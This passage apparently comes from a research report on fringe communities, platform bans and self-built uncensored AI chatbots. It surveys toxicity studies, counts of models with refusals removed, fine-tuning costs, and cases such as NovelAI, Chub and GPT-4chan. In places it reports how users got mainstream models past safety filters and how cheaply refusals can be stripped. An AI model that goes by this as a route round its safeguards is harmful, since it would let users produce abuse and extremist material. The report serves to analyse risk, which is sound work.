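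About 5% of users became markedly more toxic, with their toxicity scores rising by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported increase of over 70% is relative to the typical user's score before the ban, which was 0.137. For someone who started at 0.3, the same rise would be an increase of about a third.

In 14 of the 15 communities, the people who left Reddit had been more toxic than those who stayed, so their departure alone would have lowered the community's average toxicity. The 6.6% figure is not affected by this because it compares the same people before and after. It does not include anything the people who left wrote on other sites.

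A follow-up, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), added the missing comparison group of about 17,000 users from r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics, three large subreddits that Reddit had not banned. Only about 2% of these users stopped posting, so most of the departures from the banned communities were probably a response to the ban. The estimated drop in toxicity was smaller than before, at 4.1%.

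The comparison also makes it more likely that the ban provoked a small minority. In the comparison subreddits, at most 0.22% of users had their average toxicity change by more than 0.25 in either direction. The proportion was usually higher in the banned communities, and it reached almost 6% in one. Among these users, increases outnumbered decreases in 11 of the 15 banned communities. A few angry comments can shift the average of someone who rarely posts, but the pattern persisted among users who posted steadily. In general, the people whose toxicity rose sharply did not also post much more, which limited how many others would see it.

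In *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022) tested whether posting on a banned community's new site affects how members behave on Reddit. They studied r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum for feminists who hold that being a woman depends on biological sex. They paired each person who was active on both sites with someone who posted only on Reddit after the ban but had been similar before it, for example in toxicity and involvement.

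Over the 18 weeks after r/The_Donald's move, people active on both sites became 68% more toxic on Reddit, a rise 23 percentage points larger than their counterparts'. The extra rise was 41 points for r/GenderCritical, which had only 176 people active on both sites, and 20 points for r/Incels, which had only 286. There was no clear evidence that the gap in toxicity kept widening for r/Incels, perhaps because a similar forum, r/Braincels, was still open on Reddit.

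The timing is partly consistent with an effect of the new sites. Most of the people active on both sites first posted on the new one between weeks 8 and 12, and the gap widened faster after about week 8. But the gap had begun to open earlier, when only a tenth of them had posted there. They may already have been reading the new site, or they may have been getting angrier anyway and joined for that reason.

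Russo and colleagues found that even the members who simply stayed on Reddit became more toxic, while Cima and colleagues found that they became slightly less so. Different start dates may explain part of the disagreement. For r/The_Donald, Russo and colleagues start counting from February 2020, when Reddit stopped most members from posting. Cima and colleagues start from the official ban in June, so they would count any rise in toxicity that spring as part of the "before" period, making the months after the ban look calmer by comparison. The dates can't explain the disagreement over r/GenderCritical, because both teams use June for that community. There the difference may come from the samples, since Russo and colleagues chose people who resembled those who moved, whereas Cima and colleagues included all regular members. Toxicity could have fallen slightly on average among the regulars while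 rising among the most committed.

### Gab, Gettr and Voat

Binghamton University reports that people suspended from Twitter or Reddit tended to become more toxic and post more often after moving to Gab. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) found that Gab as a whole also became more toxic after the bans of January 2021, while toxicity on Reddit and Twitter rose only briefly. Neither result necessarily means that the bans changed anyone's views, because Gab allows more toxic posts than Twitter or Reddit, and an influx of angry users would raise its average toxicity.

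In a study described by the political science site Good Authority, Gab users wrote more than three times as many hateful posts on Gab after Twitter suspended them as before, while similar users whom Twitter had not suspended did not change. The suspended users also mentioned hate groups' accounts more often. This is the best evidence that losing an account can make someone's behaviour worse, but hateful posts on Gab would also rise if people wrote there what they used to write on Twitter. Twitter may also have suspended people just as they were becoming more extreme.

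By contrast, Mekacher and colleagues found that 1,588 verified Gettr users who were also active on Twitter were more toxic on Twitter (a median toxicity score of 0.09) than on Gettr (0.04). On Twitter they could quote and insult Democratic politicians, but hardly any Democrats used Gettr. The 454 users whom Twitter had banned were about as toxic on Gettr as those who had kept both accounts, but much more active, with 53% posting on an average day compared with 10%. The banned users' old tweets were no longer available, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the ban had changed their behavior.

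The Gettr result is a reason not to treat low toxicity as a sign of moderate views. A forum where everyone agrees that an election was stolen can be quite civil. An AI assistant that agrees with its users gives them even less reason to be rude, so toxicity scores would be a poor way to check whether it was making them more extreme.

New arrivals may also affect people who were never part of the banned community. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) studied six Voat communities that were unrelated to extremism and covered jokes, games, technology, pictures, animated images and videos. Their average toxicity doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in mid-2018, and stayed there until the site closed. Reddit's equivalent of the jokes community, r/funny, showed no such rise.

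The researchers found that until 2018, people who arrived after a Reddit ban mostly replied to one another and ignored the established members. After Reddit banned the QAnon forum in September 2018, newcomers and established members mixed much more, but by then many of the established members had themselves arrived after earlier bans. In most months, fewer than 5% of newcomers became as well connected as the top tenth of established members. On this account, the newcomers changed the tone of these communities through their numbers, without taking over the leading positions.

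The explanation is plausible, but the authors call their results descriptive rather than causal. They couldn't follow individuals from Reddit to Voat, so their "newcomers" include people who found Voat in some other way. The number of active established members also fell from about 800 to about 200, and if the politer ones were more likely to leave, their departure would account for part of the doubling. The difference between the platforms also varied by community, with Voat's jokes community 81% more toxic than its Reddit equivalent over the whole period and its technology community only 2% more toxic.

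### How much worse would they have to become?

A community that shrinks and becomes more hostile may do more harm in total or less. Suppose it has *N* members who do an average amount of harm *h* each, so the total is *N·h*. It then loses a share *s* of its members, and the average among the rest becomes *h′*. Total harm grows only if

*N*(1 − *s*)·*h′* > *N·h*, which means *h′*/*h* > 1/(1 − *s*).

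If 60% of members leave, the average harm per remaining member has to rise by a factor of 2.5 (1/0.4) before total harm grows. If 50% leave, it has to double, and if 90% leave, it has to rise tenfold.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether it would be desirable for posting to fall by 50% while each user became 10% more toxic. If only the number of toxic posts mattered, the answer would be yes, because that number would fall by 45% (0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55). r/The_Donald lost 63% of its active users, so toxic posts per user would have had to rise 2.7-fold to keep the total unchanged. The remaining users posted 31% more each, and the toxic share of their posts about target groups rose by 42%. If the toxic share of their other posts rose as much, each user's toxic output rose about 1.9-fold, and the community's total fell by roughly 30%.

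The break-even calculation is too favorable to bans in one respect, because it assumes that people who leave do no further harm, when some will carry on elsewhere. If those who left continued at half their former rate, the threshold for a 60% loss would fall from 2.5 to 1.75.

The factor of 2.5 includes the effect of selection as well as any change in individuals. Suppose the 60% who left had done only 20% of the harm. The remaining 40% had then done 80% of it, so their average was already twice that of the whole community before anyone left. They would have to become only 25% more harmful for the total to start growing. This is more realistic than assuming that members leave at random, since casual members are usually the first to leave.

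However, a fall in newcomers can keep reducing harm for years. If incels.co really attracted 96% fewer new posters a day than r/Incels, the people who would otherwise have joined may matter more than the members it kept.

The most serious harm that averages over users can miss is rare violence by a few people. Imagine a forum of 10,000 members, ten of whom each have a 1% chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, so the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year. A ban drives away 6,000 members but none of these ten, and isolation among hard-liners doubles their chance to 2%. The expected number of attacks rises to 0.2 a year, while the average toxicity of the 4,000 remaining members hardly changes. A ban could also halve the risk by taking away the audience that was encouraging the ten, and averages over thousands of users can't distinguish between these cases.

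### From posts to violence

None of these studies of bans measured whether members committed more or less violence than they would have without the ban. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call the link between their online measures and real-world harm "still fuzzy".

Some evidence links online messages to offline action in one violent group, the Proud Boys. Bailard, Tromble and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Your Heads Held High Boys!*, compared the group's Telegram messages with records of events its members took part in over 31 months. When members expressed more grievances online, the group was more likely to take part in violence afterwards. Appeals to pride and solidarity predicted participation in events, and participation also predicted more such appeals.

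This result gives some reason to watch for a rise in grievance after a ban, but it may not apply to other communities. The Proud Boys organise street confrontations, so angry messages may be part of preparing for an event that leaders have already planned. An anti-vaccine forum might become just as angry without anyone on it planning violence. The result also concerns expressions of grievance, which a toxicity score doesn't measure.

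The Gettr study offers similar but weaker evidence. In the days before supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023, Portuguese-speaking Gettr users began to interact much more densely, discussing claims that the election had been rigged, and a small number of accounts dominated the network. Mekacher and colleagues conclude that a platform that looks largely inactive can mobilise people quickly. But a large political event would produce a burst of activity on almost any platform, and their data can't show whether Gettr helped to cause the riot or whether bans from Twitter had made it more likely.

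## How easily can a community get a model of its own, and who is making them?

A community can have an uncensored model running within hours, because hobbyists have already published thousands of them. Making a model that argues for the community's own beliefs takes more work, although the computing is cheap. The third of the five claims in the chain, that a community can make or obtain a model, is probably the easiest to satisfy.

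### What a community needs

Anyone setting up an assistant for a community needs a model to start from, a computer powerful enough to run it, and a way for members to reach it, such as a website or a Telegram bot. If the assistant is to speak from the community's viewpoint, they also need instructions or texts that express that viewpoint. Someone has to know how to put all this together and be willing to keep it working.

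A community can get a model for free, since companies publish good ones. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) calculated when a propagandist would save money by training a new one instead. It cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and assumed that fine-tuning an open model would cost $600. On its assumptions, training from scratch was worthwhile only for someone who wanted more than 410 million pieces of text. A forum whose 10,000 members each asked for 20 answers a day would take over five years to reach that number. The prices are out of date, but the difference is so large that the conclusion almost certainly still holds.

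Serving members can be cheap too. One commercial service charges $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) that its uncensored model reads, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of altered models by the AI security company 10a Labs. If 1,000 members each sent 20 messages a day, averaging 1,000 tokens including the earlier conversation, the community would pay $4 a day for the model to read them, plus a charge for its answers. Such services are uncommon, though. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found only one uncensored model among the 529 offered by a large reseller of access to models. A hosting company can also drop a customer, as the Daily Stormer's suppliers did, but a community that has kept a copy of its model can load it onto another company's machines.

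### Instructions, downloads and fine-tuning

Writing instructions for an existing chatbot takes the least effort, but it was not always enough. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how researchers who wanted extremist text from OpenAI's GPT-2 fine-tuned it on manifestos and speeches, making a separate model for each of four ideologies: white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a short prompt could get consistent far-right text out of GPT-3, with no specialist knowledge and no fine-tuning. GPT-3 came before today's refusal training, so a mainstream assistant would now decline much of this.

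Instructions still work well for views that an assistant doesn't refuse to express. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested how closely models could reproduce the attitudes of 207 subreddits. Telling a model which community to imitate brought its answers much closer to that community's average attitude, especially with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Matching the average doesn't mean members would accept the chatbot as one of their own. A small or secretive group would have to describe its beliefs in the instructions, because the model's training data may not cover them.

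Downloading an uncensored model takes somewhat more effort, since somebody has to install it on a suitable computer. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough to remove a model's refusals, as Michigan Public reported. Most communities don't need to remove the refusals themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has altered. In April 2026, researchers from NCITE (2026), an American counterterrorism research centre, let members of Congress question several such models. Representative Andrew Ogles said afterwards that most were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

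A community can also give instructions to an uncensored model, which avoids most refusals without fine-tuning. This is probably the best option for a group that wants a partisan chatbot quickly. 10a Labs found that builders of hacking tools already work this way, mostly taking an existing uncensored model and supplying the malicious purpose through prompts and the surrounding software.

Even an uncensored model may not give a racist community what it wants. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19%, and larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones. Compliance increased least for requests that called for prejudice or stereotypes. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who alter models care more about removing other kinds of refusal.

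Fine-tuning on the community's own texts is the most laborious route. The usual shortcut leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts their effect. A model has many grids of weights, and one might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter for that grid consists of two narrow grids, 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096, which multiply together to give a full-sized grid of changes. The two hold about 524,000 numbers, or about 3% as many, so training them needs much less memory than training every weight.

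It doesn't take many texts to change a model's style. *When Detection Fails* (2025) describes training adapters for two small Llama models on rented computers, using either 800 or 2,000 tweets. Members of r/The_Donald used to write more than 20,000 posts a day. But the adapters were only meant to imitate tweets. To train an assistant that can answer questions about a doctrine, somebody has to write or check suitable questions and answers.

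The computing costs little. *Large Language Model Soft Ideologization via AI-Self-Consciousness* (2023) estimated that shifting a GPT model's attitudes on chosen subjects would cost between a few tens and a few hundred dollars. The model doesn't have to be large either. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* repeated its GPT-4.1 experiments on Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters (weights), small enough for a good home computer. Training on slanted texts about economics again moved the model's answers to the left or right across ten areas of politics.

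Making a model write like a community is harder than giving it the community's slant. *CommunityLM* (2022) trained a tiny model on tweets by Republicans or Democrats, using a single gaming graphics card. About two-thirds of the generated tweets that the researchers checked were already in the training data, so the model was mostly copying. Larger models have a subtler problem. Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, trained adapters on more than 16 million comments from 112 subreddits connected with city life, sorting the users into communities in five different ways. They found a trade-off between how recognisable each community was in the output and how closely the output resembled what people really write, so a community that wants a distinctive voice may get a model that exaggerates it.

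Mike Adams, the founder of Natural News, said on the podcast Man in America that building the site's model, Enoch, had taken about fifteen months. He described himself as a coder who had run software teams. He also started with an unusually large archive: in an announcement quoted by the blog Respectful Insolence, he spoke of millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors. The blog doubted that this was enough to develop a chatbot. That would be a fair objection to training a model from scratch, but Adams had said he would build on open-source systems. Fine-tuning a model usually takes hours or days, so most of the fifteen months presumably went on other work, such as preparing the documents and testing the answers.

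### The census of uncensored models

10a Labs searched the main public model-sharing site for uncensored models, using several dozen keywords and the pages of known producers, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. Compressed copies store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer.

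Production jumped in late 2025, after a programmer released software that automated most of the work. Until then people had published about 89 originals a month, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. In early 2026, 54% of new originals showed signs of that software. The other 46% would be roughly 155 a month, still well above 89, so the software may not explain the whole increase. But some of those 155 may have been made with it too, because about a fifth of all originals don't show how their makers altered them.

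At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. Most producers don't copy other people's models, so the few large-scale copiers keep everyone else's work in circulation. 10a Labs argues that deleting an original therefore achieves little. After the data collection ended, one of the three big copiers disappeared from the site along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that these models survive elsewhere, which is likely, but doesn't count how many.

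The totals are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The search also left out other sharing sites and private collections, and it could easily miss a community-tuned model whose name and description contain none of the keywords, perhaps one named after a saint or a political party.

Other counts differ mainly in what they include. Sokhansanj found 8,608 altered models by September 2025, but that figure includes copies and models from before 2024, and the search terms included "roleplay", which also brings up models made for fiction. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that the same site listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. That listing probably includes copies too. The story also cites NCITE research that found models altered by this technique now outnumber those altered in other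 ways. The sources agree that the supply has grown quickly, and it was already large before the jump in late 2025.

None of them shows how many people use the models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of altered models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular unaltered model. One person can download the same model many times, and a tenth of the altered models had no download figures. Models from twenty accounts made up 86% of the recorded downloads, so most of the thousands of altered models probably have very few users. Altered models made up less than half a percent of the roughly two million models on the site.

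### What people build with them

The census gives a better idea of purpose when it turns to applications, the programs that people build around a model. 10a Labs searched a large site for sharing code and identified 1,643 applications that used an uncensored model or recommended one:

| Purpose | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| General chat | 37% |
| Cybersecurity | 16% |
| Document processing | 16% |
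| Erotic role-play and stories | about 6% |
| Other, including coding | about 25% |

GPT-5 classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that depends on having no safeguards. It labelled the other 75% "ambiguous". The results contain no harmless category, so a program that summarises legal documents with an uncensored model would be labelled ambiguous at best. No human checked these labels either. Most of the applications attracted little interest, with an average of about seven "stars", the bookmarks programmers give projects they like.

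Political and religious movements do not appear among the purposes. This is weak evidence of their absence, because the categories describe what a program does, so a chatbot for white nationalists would count as general chat. A movement is also unlikely to publish the code behind its website. But the other uses are varied enough to explain the supply of models without any demand from fringe communities. Hobbyists wanted models for chat, security work and erotica, and an extremist group such as The Base can use the same ones.

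Refusals helped create the supply of uncensored models. Michigan Public reports that the developer of one program for removing refusals told NPR that a "very small set of entities" was deciding what is acceptable, and that this was stifling. Like Gab's users, he objected to the big AI companies, but he made his tool for anyone who wanted it. In many cases, therefore, a rejected community doesn't have to build its own assistant, because an uncensored model was available before the community looked for one.

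Ease of use seems to affect how many applications people build more than the number of available models does. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the jump in new models, and coincided with improvements in software that makes models easier to install. The census found 110 applications that connected an uncensored model to Telegram, so a fringe community with a channel there could let its followers use a model without installing it.

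### How far behind the models are

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open-weight ones. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), closed models held the top eight places in October 2026 on the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and open-weight models were a few months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag between January and May 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it to be about as good overall as a closed model from December 2025.

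The lag is longer on some tests. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, covers 17 tests and measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By 2026 the lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The analysts suspect that developers of open-weight models have partly trained for the public tests. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, also rates closed models as more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

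A few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where the UK government's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten for earlier models. The October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. A community that wants a chatbot to defend its doctrine would hardly notice such a delay, since closed models could already write persuasive essays years ago.

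Size is a bigger obstacle, because the best open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so you would need more than 40 of them just to hold the model.

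In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one of these cards, then priced at under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. Osman (2026) forecast in a talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, that a single card would be able to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. If CAISI's comparison is right, home users would then be about two years behind the best closed models.

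Most people have hardware much less powerful than a top gaming card, and the supply of uncensored models reflects this. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, and about half of all the altered models came from Meta's Llama family, including many old versions. Older models of this size are much weaker than newer ones. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing would get about 25%, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from July 2024 scored 26%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. A model of about the same size from May 2025 scored 61%, and GPT-5 scored 85% that August.

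A follower who installs a typical uncensored model at home will therefore find it much worse than ChatGPT at most everyday tasks. A community can close most of that gap by renting machines that can run one of the largest open-weight models, as long as it can keep paying for them.

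## When AI services tightened their rules before, did users build replacements?

Users have built replacements several times, once within days of a new rule. The best-documented cases concern fiction, romance and sex, not politics. They probably overstate how strongly refusals would push a political community to build its own assistant, because a ban on erotica denies some users what they came for, whereas ChatGPT refuses a conspiracy theorist only occasionally. But they could also understate it, since the QAnon followers on Reddit were much more willing to move than people who mocked strangers as a pastime.

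### AI Dungeon and NovelAI

AI Dungeon is a text game in which players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. The Utah startup Latitude launched it in late 2019 and later ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, WIRED). Then OpenAI's monitoring showed that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to take immediate action, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

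On 26 April 2021 Latitude switched on a filter without telling the players. It also caught harmless phrases, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Latitude's own account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, attributes this to a rushed choice between writing a filter quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked all sex and fantasy violence. The automatic system banned some players by mistake and others for text that the AI had written.

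Most of the anger was about censorship in general and about privacy. Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content* reports that players feared the list of forbidden subjects would keep growing and were upset that staff could review private stories. Many players were affected. A researcher quoted in Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica* estimated that almost half were involved in sexual stories. A month later, about 100 extracts from players' stories appeared on 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor labelling data for one of OpenAI's suppliers.

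The substitute, NovelAI, appeared almost at once. Its founders had a working prototype within two days of teaming up, according to CoreWeave, the company that rented them computing power. The Utah Business reporter watched membership of NovelAI's chat server grow from zero to over 6,000 in a few days, before the service was available to try. In a Reddit thread started by ainiwaffles, NovelAI's community manager, an early user recalled that several AI Dungeon players had built the service because of how Latitude handled private data. The developers fine-tuned an open-weight model on novels and short stories, encrypted what users wrote, and let new users import their old adventures.

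NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers after about three months, according to CoreWeave, a supplier advertising its work and the only source for these figures. Lee reports in *‘AI Dungeon’ Creator Nick Walton Uses AI to Generate Infinite Gaming Storylines*, a podcast summary from the chipmaker NVIDIA, that AI Dungeon had over 1.5 million users and gained about 150,000 a month. Those numbers appear to come from Latitude. Even if everyone who registered with NovelAI came from AI Dungeon, they made up less than 3% of AI Dungeon's users. The share of active players may have been much higher, because the 1.5 million includes people who tried the game once. Still, at 150,000 new users a month, AI Dungeon would have gained 40,000 in about eight days.

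Both services survived. Latitude stopped reading players' stories in August 2021, and Techdirt reports that it agreed with OpenAI to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of having them blocked. It later changed its main supplier and stopped depending on any single one, much as the owner of Kiwi Farms did. Today it doesn't moderate unpublished single-player stories, according to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*. In 2026, GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* described a community of "millions of players", which is probably the company's phrase. NovelAI went on to train its own models. Its *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024) announced a switch to a version of Meta's Llama 3 and said that NovelAI was generating 4.8 million images a day.

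### Character.AI, Pygmalion and Chub

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and let people chat with invented or famous characters. It soon added a filter against sexual content, and many users blamed the filter when long conversations stopped making sense, according to Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture.

By December some 4chan users were training their own models in a project called Pygmalion, which described its founders as people "deprived of freedom by other chatbot services". The models were free, but running the popular six-billion-parameter version at home took a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. People without one could use a network of volunteers' computers. The project's guide had about 293,000 views, but views, like downloads, are a poor measure of how many people used the models. The builders released a third generation, based on a model from the French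 company Mistral, after what Pygmalion called "a long road fraught with delays".

Chub, a site for sharing and chatting with characters, did better commercially. Its founder, who goes by Lore, said in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024) that Character.AI's restrictions had spurred him to create it. The site opened in March 2023 as a place to swap characters and made little money. In July it added a chat service built on Meta's Llama 2, priced from $5 a month, and by January 2024 Lore claimed more than $1 million in annualised revenue. At a minimum of $60 a year each, $1 million in subscriptions would mean at most about 16,700 paying users at a time.

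Weiss and Sternlicht found that Chub's most popular scenarios involved sexual role-play with children. People had set up the site to escape a ban on all sexual chat, but it also served users whom almost any mainstream company would refuse. A broad rule can therefore help create a service that the worst-behaved users could not have sustained alone.

Janitor AI, another role-play site, began as a customer of OpenAI. It opened in June 2023 and had about 3 million users by September, according to its founder, Jan Zoltkowski, in Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023). OpenAI sent a cease-and-desist letter in July, and Zoltkowski began building a model from an open one, using users' past conversations on the site. Some users opened their own developer accounts with OpenAI and connected them to Janitor, at up to 12 cents for 750 words. OpenAI had already banned one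 of these users, who planned to buy a new phone number for less than a dollar if banned again.

In 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality*, hobbyists describe getting OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to do erotic role-play despite the filters. People went to this trouble because they thought the big companies' models wrote better. A replacement website could therefore still run on a mainstream model, and many people who had supposedly left mainstream AI were still using it through another site.

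In September 2024, Character.AI retired its old website and users complained of stricter filters. One developer responded with OpenCharacter (2024), a copy of the old site that used open models through a reseller. Building a substitute had become much easier by then, because this developer only had to build the site, whereas Pygmalion's founders had needed to train a model.

Character.AI doesn't seem to have suffered much from its original filter. More than a year later, it was reportedly seeking investment at a $5 billion valuation. The effect of its later limits on minors is harder to judge. *Character Flaws*, an early 2025 study by the online network analysis company Graphika, collected the 20,000 most popular posts from each of eight subreddits about character chatbots. Recommendations of less restricted services were one of five main themes, and one of the subreddits was called r/CharacterAIrunaways.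 Reddit users also discussed a reported tightening of moderation after the suicide of a teenage user. But the Voat figures showed that talk about moving can be a poor guide to how many people move. Graphika also didn't separate minors from adults who disliked the new rules, so its data can't be used to measure how many minors moved.

The same study gives the best comparison between erotic and extremist demand. Graphika searched five character platforms, including Chub and Janitor, and found more than 10,000 characters presented as sexualised minors but fewer than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters on any one platform. Organised groups helped one another build the erotic characters, while individuals seemed to have made most of the extremist ones. The search would have missed characters with coded names, and serious neo-Nazi groups may have no interest in role-play sites. Even so,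 extremists had made far less effort to build characters, despite the loose rules and simple tools.

Graphika also found that communities promoting eating disorders made "anorexia coaches", mainly on Character.AI. These communities existed long before chatbots and had technically skilled members, yet many of them used a popular service's own tools. They had little reason to leave while the service allowed this.

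### Replika

Replika, a companion app, has offered chat and flirtation since 2016. In early 2023, after the company changed its filters, its chatbots began making unsolicited sexual advances to users. A few weeks later the company cut back the romantic features for everyone, 404 Media reports. Users who thought of the chatbot as a partner found that it had suddenly changed.

The clearest response came from Replika's maker, which later restored erotic role-play for existing users and launched a separate app for sexual chat, which Semafor mentions. Rival companion apps also multiplied that year, but it is unclear how many people left Replika for them, or whether they left because of the removal.

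Replika imposed its new rule suddenly and had perhaps the most attached users of all, but no replacement built by those users is as well documented as NovelAI. One likely reason is that they were attached to a particular companion, whose history was on the company's servers and would have been missing from a new chatbot. People who left AI Dungeon for NovelAI could take their stories with them, so attachment to those stories was less of a reason to stay.

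### The 4chan model and the LLaMA leak

The two most notorious cases have less to do with refusals. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, released a model he had fine-tuned on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, 4chan's politics board. He also let it post there. Mellor (2022) reported in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* that experts were appalled. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, Kilcher said he got the idea from Elon Musk's claim that Twitter had more bots than it admitted. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so its refusals can't have been the cause.

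The model was community-tuned in this report's sense, although the community hadn't made it or asked for it. Vee notes in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download it. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, restricted access to it and then removed it.

Someone who later trained two more models on 4chan posts wrote in Hugging Face's *GPT4chan Series Release* that no serious ones had appeared for a long time after Kilcher's. One of the new models used a base model from January 2025, so it came at least two and a half years after his. The developer thought it was fun to talk to an imitation of 4chan, and left /pol/ out of the training data. Somebody may have kept a private model in the meantime. But the posts were public and good open models were free, so the gap was more likely due to a lack of interest than a lack of means.

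The leaked LLaMA model reached 4chan a week after Meta released it on 24 February 2023. *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) describes users posting screenshots of antisemitic answers within about two weeks. To mock their enemies, they also made characters such as "Antifa Patty", a vegan who calls almost everything racist or capitalist. Some of this work used Character.AI, a mainstream service, so the users were not only trying to escape restrictions.

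The screenshots show that people could get bigoted text out of a chatbot, but not how many people used it or whether anyone had fine-tuned the model rather than just giving it instructions. The users' boasts about defeating LLaMA's safety features are also somewhat doubtful, because the leaked version was a base model with hardly any refusal training. Curiosity and the pleasure of causing offence explain the episode at least as well as frustration with refusals does. The leak mattered more to people who wanted to build a business. Eight founders of uncensored chatbot services, including Chub's, told Weiss and Sternlicht that they used or had used Meta's models.

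### Why some replacements lasted

| Case | Sudden rule | Attached users | Usable open model | Skilled builders | Way to charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Subscriptions | Still expanding in 2024 |
| Pygmalion | Partly | Yes | Yes, but weak | Yes | No, the models were free | New model after long delays |
| Chub | No, months earlier | Yes | Yes, from July 2023 | Yes | Subscriptions | Still prominent in 2025 |
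| Replika | Yes | Yes | Weak at the time | Unclear | Not applicable | Company partly reversed the rule |
| Kilcher's 4chan model | No | No | Yes | One outsider | No | Host removed it |
| LLaMA on 4chan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No lasting service known |

NovelAI and Chub both had attached users, a usable open model, skilled builders and paying customers. A sudden rule helped NovelAI by making thousands of people look for a substitute in the same week, but Chub grew without one. Skilled builders and an open model were not enough, since 4chan had both in 2023. Payment probably explains much of why Chub grew while Pygmalion struggled for long periods, because someone has to pay for the machines every month.

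Six cases can't establish which condition matters most, especially since several conditions usually occurred together. The sample is also biased towards success, because journalists are less likely to cover users who complain about a filter, fail to build anything and give up.

Good open models are now easy to get, and OpenCharacter shows that a single developer can do what once took a team. But better technology doesn't supply attached users or regular income. People who want erotic fiction will pay for it every month, but a political movement may have to rely on donations, as Nicholas Fuentes did for his broadcasts, or on a wealthy supporter.

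## Which fringe communities already have their own assistants?

Two fringe communities have a working assistant built for them: the anti-vaccine and alternative-health followers of Natural News, and the far-right users of Gab. In both cases, the owner of a media business built the assistant, rather than a group of frustrated members. The other documented cases are a commercial chatbot that conspiracy influencers like to quote, a Nazi project that may never have worked, and a few chatbots that imitate Hitler. There is no reliable count of regular users for any of them.

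### Neo and Enoch

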